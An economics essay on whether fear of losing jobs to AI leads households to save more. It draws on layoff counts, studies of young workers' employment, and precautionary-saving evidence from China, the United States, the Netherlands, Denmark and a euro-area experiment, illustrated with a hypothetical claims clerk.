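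Announced job cuts have fallen overall, while those that employers blame on AI have risen. Blumenfeld counts 692,510 announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that employers attributed 142,393 of them to AI, about a fifth of the total and 160% more than a year earlier. Davis and von Wachter put all American layoffs at about 9 million a quarter in 2011. The monthly figures vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, but for only about 1,200 in October by the Goldman count that Wilkins (2026) cites in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. Wilkins adds that evidence of productivity gains from AI at work is still scarce, so the stated reason may not be the real one.

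The clerk has more cause for concern than most workers. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the count, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, now cite AI as a reason for cuts, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

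So far, the clearest change has affected people trying to start a career. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no such gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more, and the declines were in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate work. Base pay hardly changed, but it excludes bonuses and shares, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen note in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026).

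These findings do not establish the cause of the trend. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the rise in unemployment risk in exposed occupations to early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared young and older workers in exposed and other industries and found a recent relative fall of about 16% in young people's employment. The same calculation gives 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for that of 2008–09. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those periods, but this time they have not. The cause has little effect on how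 large a reserve a young worker needs today, but it affects how long the risk will last.

### How much the null results rule out

Most studies that compare occupations by AI exposure have found no clear fall in overall employment. A second paper by Meng and Chen, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), examined how much job loss is still compatible with such results. American workers report using generative AI for about 4% to 6% of their work hours and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours with it. Meng and Chen calculated that in the extreme case, where employers turned all of the saved time into fewer jobs, employment would fall by 0.36% for every 1% of work hours spent using AI. They then repeated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale University, using national survey data. The data were compatible with a fall as large as 0.39%, so they could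 not rule out the extreme case. A different comparison allowed a fall of up to 0.45%, against 0.35% in the extreme case.

Neither comparison can therefore rule out that employment has already fallen by an hour for every hour saved. But both central estimates show exposed occupations doing slightly better than others, so they don't suggest that this has happened. The calculation assumes that all occupations respond alike and that AI use rises in proportion to exposure. Meng and Chen also chose some of its settings after seeing the results.

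The extreme case would mean losing only one or two jobs in every hundred, but risks of that size matter to savers. In Carroll's simulations, the average reserve nearly doubled when the yearly chance of having no income rose from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200. Losing a job is usually less severe than a year without income, so an equal rise in the risk of job loss would increase saving by less. Still, AI could raise that risk enough to change how much people want to save, even if the increase is too small to detect in employment data.

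Workers' fears may not match the measured risk well, although in the past they followed the labour market closely. Davis and von Wachter found that anxiety about job loss rose quickly when conditions worsened, most of all after the 2008 financial crisis. By contrast, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) describes persistent fear without a wave of layoffs. Warnings from the industry may contribute to this fear. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen in jobs exposed to AI relative to others, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The two men were describing different periods, and current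 unemployment is weak evidence for or against a job loss that a worker expects in 2030.

### A reserve that grows over five years

Suppose the clerk used to want three months' income in reserve, $15,000, and fear of AI raises her target to five months, $25,000. If the target rises evenly over five years and she keeps up with it, she saves an extra $2,000 a year, or 3.3% of her income. After that, if her pay grows by 2% a year, she adds only $200 a year, or about 0.3% of her income, to keep the additional $10,000 in line with her pay. If the target instead rises by the same amount in one year and she keeps up with it, she has to save an extra $10,000 that year, or about 17% of her income.

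Few people can cut their spending by a sixth in a year. In Carroll's simulations, households near their savings target closed about 16% of any gap each year. The table compares that slower pace with full adjustment and leaves out pay growth.

| Year | Target rises over five years, she keeps up | Target rises over five years, she closes 16% of the gap a year | Target rises at once, she meets it that year | Target rises at once, she closes 16% of the gap a year |
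|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 1.9% | 0% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 0% | 1.6% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.6% |

When people adjust slowly, a gradual rise in risk produces a small, prolonged increase in saving that peaks in the fifth year and continues after risk stops rising. The effect would be hard to see in national figures, because if households with a tenth of all income saved an extra 3.3% of their income, the total saving rate would rise by only about a third of a percentage point.

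If the clerk's risk instead keeps rising and her target goes up by $2,000 every year, she goes on saving about 3.3% extra. With 2% pay growth, this rises to about 3.9% by the tenth year, when she would hold seven months' income. But her precautionary saving stops growing once the loss is almost certain. If her fears turn out to be exaggerated and her target falls back to three months after five years, she will have $10,000 more than she wants and can spend it.

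### Other ways to prepare

Besides saving more, a household can protect itself through retraining, which addresses the cause of the loss that Braxton and Taska identified. They suggest that policy should encourage retraining during unemployment. Retraining can lower saving at first, because the clerk pays for a course and may give up paid hours to take it. Choosing a new occupation is also difficult. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that better-paid occupations tend to have higher projected exposure. Jobs that combine above-average pay with below-average exposure are most common in hands-on work, which may not suit a claims clerk in her forties.

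Working longer hours lets her build a reserve without cutting her spending. If her employer pays for 5% more hours, she earns an extra $3,000 a year before tax, which is probably enough to save the $2,000 she wants. But her employer may have no extra work to offer if software is already doing some of her job.

Delaying retirement also helps, but less than people might expect. Suppose a worker loses her job in a good labour market, with the typical loss of $84,000, and then earns 12% less. If she discounts later pay at 5% a year, as Davis and von Wachter did, she would have to work about five years longer to make up the loss. She would also need an employer who will keep her on at that age.

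A second earner protects a household well if the two jobs do not depend on the same technology. Suppose the clerk's husband also earns $60,000, and each of them has a 10% chance of earning half as much in the second half of their career. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the couple save about $900 a year as a precaution if their risks are unrelated. If AI would cut pay in both jobs or neither, the average loss is the same, but they save about $2,300 a year because they could not do much to support each other if both lost pay.

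Shares in companies that profit from AI could in principle insure the clerk, because they should rise in value if AI reduces her income. But to make up a loss of $84,000 from shares that rise by 50%, she would have to own $168,000 worth, nearly three years' pay. The insurance could also fail, because if companies wait for a recession to lay people off, as Briggs expects, share prices may be falling when she has to sell.

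## What households did when job security changed in the past

The clerk's move from a reserve of three months' pay to five was an assumption. Economists have tried for decades to measure how much real households add to their savings when their jobs become less secure. Their estimates range from almost nothing to half of all household wealth. The evidence comes from older risks, such as mass layoffs at Chinese state firms and the arrival of cheap imports in American towns.

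### The dispute over how much wealth is precautionary

Researchers usually measure how much each household's income varies from year to year, then check whether households with more variable incomes hold more wealth than similar households with steadier incomes. Christopher Carroll and Andrew Samwick did this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. Their 1997 paper, *The Nature of Precautionary Wealth*, found that people with less certain incomes were systematically wealthier. Their 1998 paper, *How Important Is Precautionary Saving?*, estimated that people would hold 32% to 50% less wealth if everyone's income were as predictable as that of the safest group.

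In 1992, Luigi Guiso, Tullio Jappelli and Daniele Terlizzese used a survey that asked Italians how they expected their earnings to change, and concluded that precautionary saving accounted for about 2% of household wealth. Their measure of risk covered only the coming year, so it missed most of the risk of a lasting loss of earnings.

Hurst, Lusardi and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Savings and the Importance of Business Owners*, traced the high American estimates to business owners. They studied 2,144 households with heads aged 26 to 50 from the same survey Carroll and Samwick had used. At first they got much the same result, and income risk seemed to explain nearly half of all wealth. When they left out households that owned a business, about a fifth of the sample, the estimate fell to roughly zero, and the margin of error allowed for 12% at most.

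Business owners have nearly three times the wealth of other households and nearly twice the income risk. Pooling the two groups therefore makes risk and wealth correlated even if nobody saves as a precaution. Owners have other reasons to be wealthy. Only 30% have a private pension, compared with 54% of other households, so they must save more for old age. They also need working capital, and many want to leave the firm to their children. Some under-report their income, which makes their wealth look large relative to their reported income.

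Hurst and colleagues tested whether excluding business owners had lowered their estimate only because it removed the rich. When they excluded the top fifth of earners instead, risk still seemed to explain 40% of wealth, because 18% of the remaining households owned a business.

Carroll and Samwick had also found that their estimate was about zero without farmers and the self-employed. They preferred to keep these households because people whose incomes vary a lot are the ones who can show how saving responds to risk. That is reasonable if business owners save because of the risk, but Hurst and colleagues doubted that they do. They found that among business owners alone, risk seemed to explain 33% of wealth, but only 15% when the value of the business was excluded, and an owner is unlikely to keep an emergency fund in a firm that might fail. Riskier businesses also tend to pay more, which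 makes their owners wealthier even if they are no thriftier. *Precautionary and Entrepreneurial Saving* repeats the analysis with German data and reaches the same conclusion about German owners, who usually have no state pension.

Another approach is to ask people how much they want to keep for emergencies, as the Survey of Consumer Finances, a US government survey of household wealth, has done since 1995. The answers add up to less than 8% of total wealth. According to *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Mode*, almost every type of household has a motive to save for emergencies, but it does not lead young and middle-aged households to hold large amounts.

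A small share of wealth can still be a useful reserve. At that 8% rate, a household that earns $60,000 a year and has $250,000 in wealth, mostly in its house, would hold $20,000 for emergencies. This is four months' pay, close to the five months in Carroll's simulations. The low estimates are therefore compatible with the buffer-stock model, but they are evidence against the idea that fear of losing income accounts for most of a country's wealth.

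### Cautious people choose safe jobs

Business owners push the estimates up, while the tendency of cautious people to choose safe jobs pushes them down. Suppose a cautious person would hold savings of four months' pay in a safe job and seven in a risky one, while a bolder person would hold one month's pay in a safe job and three in a risky one. If cautious people take the safe jobs and bolder people the risky ones, a survey will find savings of four months' pay in safe jobs and three in risky ones. Risk will appear to reduce saving, although each person would save more in a riskier job.

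Cautious people may choose secure jobs, which can make precautionary saving look smaller than it is. *Precautionary Savings and Self-Selection* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, 2005) uses German reunification to address this problem. German civil servants have jobs for life, while most other employees do not. In communist East Germany almost nobody faced unemployment, so cautious people had little reason to seek government jobs for their security. Reunification in 1990 made some jobs far riskier than others after people had already chosen them. Among East Germans who had chosen their jobs before 1990, precautionary wealth was 22% of total wealth, compared with 13% among West Germans, who had always been able to choose security. On these figures, job choice hides about two-fifths of precautionary wealth. This estimate assumes that East and West Germans respond alike to the same risk, which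 is hard to check because they had lived under such different systems.

East Germans also saved a larger share of their income than West Germans after reunification. *The Response of Household Saving to the Large Shock of German Reunification* (Fuchs-Schündeln, 2008) found that the gap was wider for people who were older in 1990 and that it narrowed over time in every age group. The buffer-stock model predicts this narrowing after a single jump in risk. But older East Germans had fewer years left to save for retirement in the new system, so part of the gap was probably not precautionary.

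Two Norwegian studies come closer to the experience of an ordinary employee. When a firm does well or badly, its workers' pay partly follows, and they can do little about it. In a 2017 paper, Andreas Fagereng, Luigi Guiso and Luigi Pistaferri used changes in firms' performance to isolate income risk that workers had not chosen. They estimated relative prudence at about 2, the value assumed in the earlier examples about the clerk. Ordinary changes in a firm's performance are much milder than the loss of a career, so the estimate may not hold for severe losses.

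Christoph Basten, Andreas Fagereng and Kjetil Telle used tax records to follow Norwegian households in the years before and after a job loss. The households saved more and moved money into safer assets before the loss, so some of them evidently expected it. They drew down their savings afterwards. Because the study starts from people who lost their jobs, it cannot measure how many others were just as worried and saved just as much but stayed employed.

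### China breaks the iron rice bowl

The reform of China's state firms in the late 1990s is probably the closest precedent for a whole class of workers slowly losing job security. Until then, urban workers in state firms had a job for life, known as an iron rice bowl, that came with a pension and nearly free housing, schooling and health care. By 1995 and 1996, about half of state firms were losing money because of competition from private firms. In September 1997 the Communist Party decided to keep the large firms and let the small ones go. State firms laid off more than 27 million workers between 1997 and 2002, about 27% of the jobs they had in 1997, while government offices laid off very few.

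He, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the "Iron Rice Bowl"*, used government employees as a comparison group. They used surveys of 4,390 urban households in 1995 and 3,027 different ones in 2002, all with heads aged 25 to 55. They divided each household's financial wealth, such as bank deposits and shares, by the main earner's normal yearly pay. They then compared the gap in this ratio between state-firm and government households before and after the layoffs. Because cautious people may choose safe jobs, they also repeated the comparison using only workers whose jobs the government had assigned, who were still the great majority.

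| Comparison | Extra wealth of state-firm households in 1995, in months of pay | The same in 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averages | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Adjusted for age, education, health cover and other differences | −0.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Adjusted, government-assigned jobs only | −0.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| As above, leaving out households with no financial wealth | 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

He and colleagues prefer the third row, which implies that job insecurity accounts for 44% of the increase in state-firm households' financial wealth over the seven years. The fourth row implies 24%. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the 44% could be anything from a few per cent to over 80%. The result also depends heavily on the adjustments, since the simple averages give less than a third of the preferred effect.

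The differences between households support the result better than the headline number does. Workers in small, locally owned state firms, who were the most likely to lose their jobs, added much more to their savings than workers in central or provincial government firms. Households headed by women, who were also at greater risk, added more than average, as did households with a main earner under 45. The effect was small and uncertain for those aged 45 to 55, who had fewer working years left to protect. Families whose second earner also worked for a state firm held almost three months' more pay in savings, as one would expect if both jobs could disappear together.

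Over the same period, the government was selling homes to their tenants, and home ownership in the sample rose from 42% to 80%. The share of households with free public health care fell from 71% to 35%. He and colleagues adjusted for these changes, but a state worker who lost her job also lost more of these benefits than a government employee did. No adjustment can fully separate the fear of losing a wage from the fear of losing the benefits that came with it. The 2002 survey also left out workers who had already lost or quit their state jobs, but giving more weight to the kinds of workers who had become rarer hardly changed the estimate.

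It is less clear how much of this was precautionary saving and how much was expected-loss saving. In the earlier example of a career in two halves, a 27% chance that pay will halve leads the clerk to save about $6,000 a year, of which only about $2,000 is precautionary. He and colleagues tried to account for the expected loss by using answers to a question about whether people thought their income would fall over the next five years. About 24% of state-firm workers thought so, against 11% of government employees, but accounting for the answers made almost no difference. The question did not cover the size of the fall or what people expected after five years, so some of what He and colleagues call precautionary saving is probably expected-loss saving.

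Chinese households could save more without spending less. State-firm workers' normal pay rose 63% after inflation between 1995 and 2002, though it fell further behind government pay.

### American towns borrow

Over almost the same years, American manufacturing towns lost jobs to Chinese competition, and households there took on more debt. *Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022) uses credit records for 5% of all Americans who have one. It divides the country into 732 local labour markets and ranks them by the shipping costs of the goods they made. Light, valuable goods cost little to ship relative to their price, so the factories making them were more exposed to imports. Between 1999 and 2007, China's share of American purchases rose by 6 percentage points in the industries with the lowest shipping costs and by 2 points in those with the highest.

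In areas where exposure was one standard deviation higher, debt grew 2 to 4 percentage points more over the eight years. That is $470 to $950 a person, compared with a cumulative income loss of about $2,100. Differences in exposure explain 12% to 24% of the variation in debt growth between areas, so import competition was one of several causes of the borrowing boom. These averages include many people with no connection to manufacturing. In a much smaller survey of 723 workers, those in more exposed industries borrowed nearly half of the income they lost, and their spending did not measurably fall.

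Most of the new debt was bigger mortgages for people who already had one. House prices rose 55% after inflation between 2000 and 2007, and homeowners borrowed against the gain. In areas where prices rose little, exposure to imports had no clear effect on how often homeowners borrowed this way. When prices fell after 2007, the link between imports and debt disappeared, although Chinese imports kept growing and kept hurting incomes in the exposed areas. People in those areas were then more likely to fall behind on their mortgages and lose their homes.

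The theory that people plan ahead can explain why someone would borrow after losing income, provided she thinks the loss is temporary. Barrot and colleagues use a version without precaution, in which the amount borrowed in a year is

(1−ρ)/(1−βρ) × (normal income − this year's income).

Here ρ is the share of an income loss that remains a year later, and β is the weight on later well-being, as in the Euler condition. With β at 0.96, a household borrows 96 cents for every dollar it is short if half the loss disappears each year, and 57 cents if only a twentieth does. If the loss is permanent, the household borrows nothing and cuts its spending by the full amount.

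Many of the losses from Chinese competition lasted. Barrot and colleagues used a survey of older Americans to see what people had expected. Workers in the most exposed areas put their chance of finding an equally good job within a few months of losing theirs at 49%, slightly higher than in the least exposed areas. But of those in the most exposed areas who were out of work in 2002, only 34% had a job two years later, compared with 44% in the least exposed areas. The comparison between expectations and outcomes is rough, because the two refer to different periods and the survey covers only 106 labour markets, but it fits the idea that people borrowed because they expected their old incomes to return.

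A family may also borrow to keep up the standard of living it is used to, or because selling its house would take time and money, even if it knows the loss is permanent. Barrot and colleagues did not try to measure how much of the debt came from these motives. They did rule out borrowing to start businesses, since neither small-business lending nor the share of jobs in start-ups rose with exposure.

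### Why one group saved and the other borrowed

Timing probably explains more of the difference than nationality does. The Chinese surveys covered people who still had their jobs but had watched colleagues lose theirs. They had reason to save while their pay was as high as it was likely to be. The American data include people whose income had already fallen. The Norwegian households saved before the job loss and spent their savings after it, and Chinese workers who had been laid off would presumably have drawn on their savings too.

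The two studies also measured different parts of household finances. Credit records contain no bank balances, so a worried machinist who cut her spending and built up her bank balance would not appear in Barrot's results unless her debts changed. Some people may have borrowed against their homes while they still had a job, because lenders are more willing then. The total effect of import competition on saving could therefore be smaller than the rise in debt, although spending held up in the survey, which suggests that people spent much of the money.

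People who had lost income could borrow only where credit was available. The American evidence for this is good, because the same shock led to much less borrowing where houses gained little value, and to none that Barrot and colleagues could detect after the crash. People who still have jobs need smaller reserves if they know they can borrow against their houses, as in Carroll's simulations. China's housing market was still undeveloped in 2002, so state workers there probably had to keep their reserves in the bank.

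Public support was also weaker in China, where it came through the employer. Laid-off workers were supposed to get an allowance funded equally by their old firm, the local government and the central government, but many firms had no money. In the coal mines of the north-eastern city of Fushun, 33,000 of the 35,000 laid-off workers received no basic allowance from their employer. In 2002, workers who had not paid into a pension fund held savings worth about four months' more pay than those who had. There was no such difference in 1995. American workers had Social Security and unemployment insurance, which lowers the need for a reserve. Neither study can measure how much public insurance contributed to the contrast.

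Existing wealth had a similar effect. In 1995 only 40% of state-firm households owned their home, and their savings were mostly financial. Many American households owned a home, a large asset that they could not easily spend without borrowing against it. Rising house prices made them feel, with some reason, that they already had a reserve.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

The claims clerk of 2026 is in much the same position as a Chinese state worker in 1998, earning her full pay while the firms around her cut staff. If she responded as strongly as the preferred Chinese estimate implies, she would add 6.6 months' pay, or about $33,000, to her savings. But Chinese state firms cut over a quarter of their jobs in five years, whereas Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace one worker in 11. If saving rises in proportion to the risk, which is a crude assumption, she would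 add about $11,000. That is a little over two months' pay and close to the increase assumed in her five-year plan. Her colleagues under 45 would probably add more, but workers in their early twenties who cannot find a first job have no pay to save from.

Several differences point to a weaker response. The clerk would not lose her home or her public pension with her job. If she owns her house, she can borrow against it. After the import shock in America, middle-aged people with good credit in better-educated, higher-income neighbourhoods seem to have borrowed most, though the differences between groups were only weakly significant. Many office workers fit that description. AI may also raise some people's pay, which the loss of a lifetime job did not. One difference points to a stronger response. The layoffs in China had mostly ended by 2002, and workers could see that they had survived, but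 AI keeps improving, so a clerk who keeps her job through one round of cuts has less reason to think it was the last.

Measuring the response will be harder than it was in China, where researchers could use government employees as a comparison group because everyone knew their jobs were safe. No large group of office workers has a similar guarantee against AI. If people in lightly exposed occupations also worry and save more, comparing them with the clerk will miss the part of the increase that they share.

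The American experience is a better guide to what may happen after displacement. Briggs expects employers to wait for a recession to cut jobs. If they do, home-equity loans will be a poor substitute for savings, because house prices may be falling and lenders may refuse. Workers may also misjudge how long a loss will last. If AI halves the clerk's pay and she believes that half of the gap will close each year, the formula above implies that she will borrow about $29,000 in the first year to keep up her spending. But Braxton and Taska found that displaced workers from fast-changing occupations tended to end up in jobs that pay less. If her pay does not recover, she will be repaying the loan out of a salary of $30,000.

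## What people who expect to lose their jobs do, including those who fear AI

The Chinese and American studies measured a worker's risk by her employer or by what her town produced. This is imprecise, because two clerks in the same office can draw opposite conclusions from the same announcement. Researchers can instead ask people how likely they think they are to lose their jobs, then track their employment and finances. Dutch and Danish economists did this with official records. Their data predate generative AI, but they help explain two recent studies of AI, one American and one from Luxembourg, whose results seem to contradict each other.

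### How well people judge their own odds

Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019), in *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances*, used two Dutch household panels in which employees estimated, from 0 to 100, their chance of losing their job within twelve months. They matched nearly 20,000 answers from 2010 to 2016 with payroll records for the twelve months each answer covered. The average answer was 17.7%, while 21.9% of workers had their contract end, or 18.1% excluding those who signed a new contract with the same firm. Only 3.8% of workers went on to unemployment benefits, and 6.7% moved straight to another employer.

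People who gave higher odds of losing their job did lose it more often, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop report that each extra percentage point of stated odds raised the chance of becoming unemployed by 1.46 points. That can't be right, because with average stated odds of 17.7%, it would put about a quarter of all workers on unemployment benefits, and fewer than 4% were receiving them. The figure looks like a raw coefficient from their statistical model, not a change in probability. If so, converting to probabilities implies that each extra point of stated odds adds about an eighth of a point to the chance of unemployment and about a quarter of a point to the chance of losing the job in any way.

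A Danish study found much the same slope. Hartmann and Leth-Petersen (2023), in *Subjective Unemployment Expectations and (Self-)Insurance*, used telephone interviews held at the start of each year from 2010 to 2016. The interviews covered 11,511 people in total, 7,306 of them more than once. Interviewers asked people how likely they were to spend time without a job in the coming year. Someone who put the chance one percentage point higher than another person was about 0.3 percentage points more likely to become unemployed.

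The Danes also greatly overestimated their risk of unemployment, giving an average answer of 17% when about 6% became unemployed. About half answered zero, so a large minority of very worried people pulled the average up. As groups, men and women, young and old, and people at every level of education overestimated the risk, and individuals who did so one year tended to do so again the next. The Dutch estimates look more accurate partly because their question covered any job loss, even when the person went straight into another job.

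If fears about AI follow the same pattern, a worker who expects to lose her job to AI probably faces a higher risk than her colleagues, but a lower one than she thinks. How much she saves is likely to depend on the risk she perceives.

### What worried workers do with their money

The Dutch households saved a little more when the main earner felt insecure. Each extra percentage point in the main earner's stated chance of losing their job was associated with about €8 more in savings over the calendar year, compared with an average of €418. A main earner who put the chance at 30% instead of 10% would save about €160 more, or 0.6% of the average household's disposable income. Banks reported balances only at the end of December, so the figures cover just six to eight months after most people answered.

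Pettinicchi and Vellekoop offer two reasons for the modest response. Dutch unemployment benefits replaced 70% to 75% of earlier pay, and about half of the workers whose contracts ended went straight into another one. Households could also cut back in other ways. Interpreted in the same way as the job-loss figures, the paper's results imply that a worker who put her odds of losing her job at 50% was roughly 30% less likely to buy a new car that year than one who put them at zero. Some of these workers seem to have bought a used car instead.

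The Dutch estimates compare different people, so cautious workers may hide part of the effect by choosing secure jobs, as in the older studies. Hartmann and Leth-Petersen compared the same person in different years. They measured bank deposits, which Danish banks report to the tax authority, as a share of the person's average income. They also separated people with at least two months' disposable income in the bank from people with less.

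Among people with a savings cushion, a ten-percentage-point rise in the stated odds of losing their job raised deposits by about 0.57% of a year's income, or about $340 for the claims clerk on $60,000. (The paper's text gives 0.06%, but the coefficient in its table works out to 0.57%.) Deposits did not measurably change among people without a cushion. In the buffer-stock model, people with almost no savings have the strongest reason to add to them, so the result suggests that many of them could not save more.

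An extra $340 is far less than the $11,000 that the Chinese estimate implied when scaled down to the risk from AI. Some of the gap arises because the Danes were asked about a spell without work in the coming year, in a country with good benefits. Chinese state workers faced the end of a lifetime job, and the researchers compared their savings seven years apart. People also give rough answers to questions about probability, often 10 or 50 percent, and some of the year-to-year change in their answers is noise, which makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. The clerk fears a lasting loss from AI, which puts her somewhere between the two groups, but nobody knows where.

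### Saving more and expecting to save less

Hartmann and Leth-Petersen used a formula to separate the two effects of higher job-loss odds, a lower expected income and a more uncertain one. If a worker earns Y, puts the probability of unemployment at p and would receive a share b of her pay in benefits, her expected income is lower by p(1−b)Y. Her income risk is the standard deviation, a measure of the spread around that average:

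(1−b) × Y × √(p(1−p)).

Suppose benefits would replace half of the clerk's pay if she lost her job. A 10% chance of losing it lowers her expected income by $3,000 and gives her an income risk of $9,000. At 50%, both figures are $15,000. At 90%, her expected income is $27,000 lower, but her income risk is back to $9,000 because she is almost certain to lose the job.

Danes with a financial cushion had more money in the bank at the end of years when they faced more income risk, as precautionary saving predicts. Moving from the lower quartile of risk to the upper quartile added 2.36% of a year's income to deposits. A higher expected income also went with more deposits. This is compatible with expected-loss saving because the expected loss here falls in the same year as the saving, and a person who is out of work by August has less to put away by December.

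The two effects work in opposite directions. Applying the Danish estimates to the clerk gives the following changes in her year-end savings, compared with a worker who sees no risk.

| Her odds of losing her job this year | Average change, if her odds are right | Change if she keeps her job |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$1,500 | +$2,000 |
| 50% | +$700 | +$2,900 |
| 90% | −$2,900 | +$1,000 |

These amounts are rough, because the margin of error on the effect of risk runs from about a sixth of the central estimate to nearly twice that estimate. The gain at 10% is larger than the $340 above because income risk rises fastest when the odds are near zero, and the $340 is an average over all starting points.

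Still, the gap between the columns matters for any survey about saving. A researcher who looks at bank records a year later will find that most workers who feared losing their jobs kept them and saved more, as in the last column. A worker predicting her own saving in January has to allow for the chance that she will lose her pay, so her honest answer is closer to the middle column. These estimates imply that once she puts that chance above about 60%, she should expect to save less than if she had no worries.

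*Subjective Unemployment Expectations and Precautionary Behavior* (Hartmann, 2025) examines unemployment among people whom respondents knew only through someone else, such as a sibling's former classmate or a colleague's partner, who were therefore unlikely to share their employer or town. When the share of these people out of work rose by one percentage point, respondents raised their estimate of their own chance of unemployment by 0.2 points. They became slightly more likely to join an unemployment insurance fund and moved more often to jobs with lower staff turnover, but their bank deposits did not measurably change.

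That result is weaker evidence against precautionary saving than it looks. On the earlier Danish estimate, a 0.2-point increase in stated odds would add about $7 to the clerk's savings, too little for a study to detect. The moves to steadier jobs are more informative because they show people reducing the risk itself, which studies of bank balances miss. An office worker who fears AI may have trouble doing the same, since many of the steady jobs she could move to involve similar tasks.

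*Job loss expectations* (Weissler, 2023) uses a European Central Bank survey to study spending. People whose job loss was unexpected cut their spending, and they cut it more if they thought the loss would last or if they lived hand to mouth. People who expected to lose their jobs but kept them did not change their spending. If they had cut back sharply beforehand, their spending would probably have recovered somewhat once the danger had passed. Perhaps the earlier cut was small, or they thought the danger had only moved to the following year.

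### An experiment on uncertainty

All of these studies rely on fears that people already have. Someone worried about her job may also be in poor health or have a failing marriage, and either could affect her saving. Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending* by changing people's uncertainty at random.

They used the same European Central Bank survey, which covers the six largest euro-area countries. In September 2020 they asked 10,248 people for the lowest and highest growth rates they thought possible for the euro-area economy over the next year, and calculated each person's uncertainty from the gap between the two answers. A typical figure was 1.5 percentage points, which corresponds to a gap of about seven points.

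Coibion and colleagues then divided people at random into five groups of about 2,050. One group received no information. Another read that professional forecasters expected growth of 5.6% in 2021 on average. A third read how far the forecasters disagreed, a fourth read both, and the last read how far forecasters disagreed about growth in the respondent's own country. Each message changed people's average forecast and their uncertainty in different proportions. By comparing the groups, the researchers could therefore estimate how uncertainty affects spending when the average forecast stays the same, which is precaution in the strict sense and excludes saving because of an expected loss.

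People who became more uncertain spent less over the following months, as measured in surveys in October 2020 and January 2021. A message of a few sentences about the economy made people less uncertain on average, so those who received it spent 0.5% to 0.8% more than those who did not. A household that spends $50,000 a year would spend $250 to $400 more if the effect lasted a year. More uncertain people were also less likely to buy holiday packages and luxury goods such as watches.

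The effect was strongest among people in riskier sectors and those with more risky investments. People seem to have treated news about the economy as news about their own pay or wealth. More uncertain households also tended to be richer and less short of money, so they had spending they could cut, like the Danes with a financial cushion.

The experiment shows that uncertainty by itself can lower spending, which comparisons between worried and unworried workers cannot establish. It took place during the pandemic, when people may have been unusually sensitive to economic news, although random assignment spread the pandemic's effects evenly across the groups. It also did not involve anyone's own job. Fear about one's own occupation could have a much larger effect, because the loss would be personal and possibly permanent.

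### The American survey about AI

Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler found for the Boston Fed that workers who feared AI were 8 points more likely to expect their saving share to fall. This runs against the idea that worried people save more as a hedge.

The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) analyzes employed respondents from a survey of about 1,300 American household heads, conducted in December 2024 and again in December 2025 as part of a New York Fed panel. Between the two waves, the share of workers who feared losing their own job to AI roughly doubled from 5%. The share of respondents who agreed that they would save a smaller fraction of their earnings next year than this year rose from 11% to 21%.

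The 8-point gap is adjusted for income, age, sex, marital status, education, race, occupation, industry and state. It is also adjusted for whether the person had already saved less in the survey year, so that a run of bad luck or habitual pessimism would not explain the result. But only 116 of the 1,356 workers listed in the Boston Fed's *Appendix to Current Policy Perspectives 26-9* were worried about AI. With a group that small, the margin of error on a share of about 20% is roughly six points either way, so the true gap could be quite small or nearly twice as large.

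Worried workers were younger than average (41 versus 45) and more likely to have a degree and to use AI at work. The next table gives the main comparisons, adjusted for other differences.

| Group | Compared with | Extra likelihood of expecting to save a smaller share |
|---|---|---|
| Worried workers | Workers who were not worried | About 8 points |
| Not worried, 2025 | Not worried, 2024 | 10 points |
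| Worried, in either year | Not worried, 2024 | About 15 points |
| Worried and over 45 | Younger and not worried | 21 points |
| Not worried but able to afford less, 2025 | Not worried and able to afford as much | 13 points |
| Worried and able to afford less, 2025 | Not worried and able to afford as much | Nearly 26 points |

Worry about AI appears to have made much less difference in 2025 than in 2024 (second and third rows). In 2025 the gap between worried and unworried workers was about 5 points, half the change among unworried workers between the two years. The 2024 gap was about 15 points, but it probably depends on the answers of around 40 people.

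Worried men were the most likely to expect to save a smaller share. Worried women were no more likely to expect this than other women, and in 2025 younger women who feared AI were less likely to. Those younger women are the only group in the survey whose answers resemble textbook precautionary saving.

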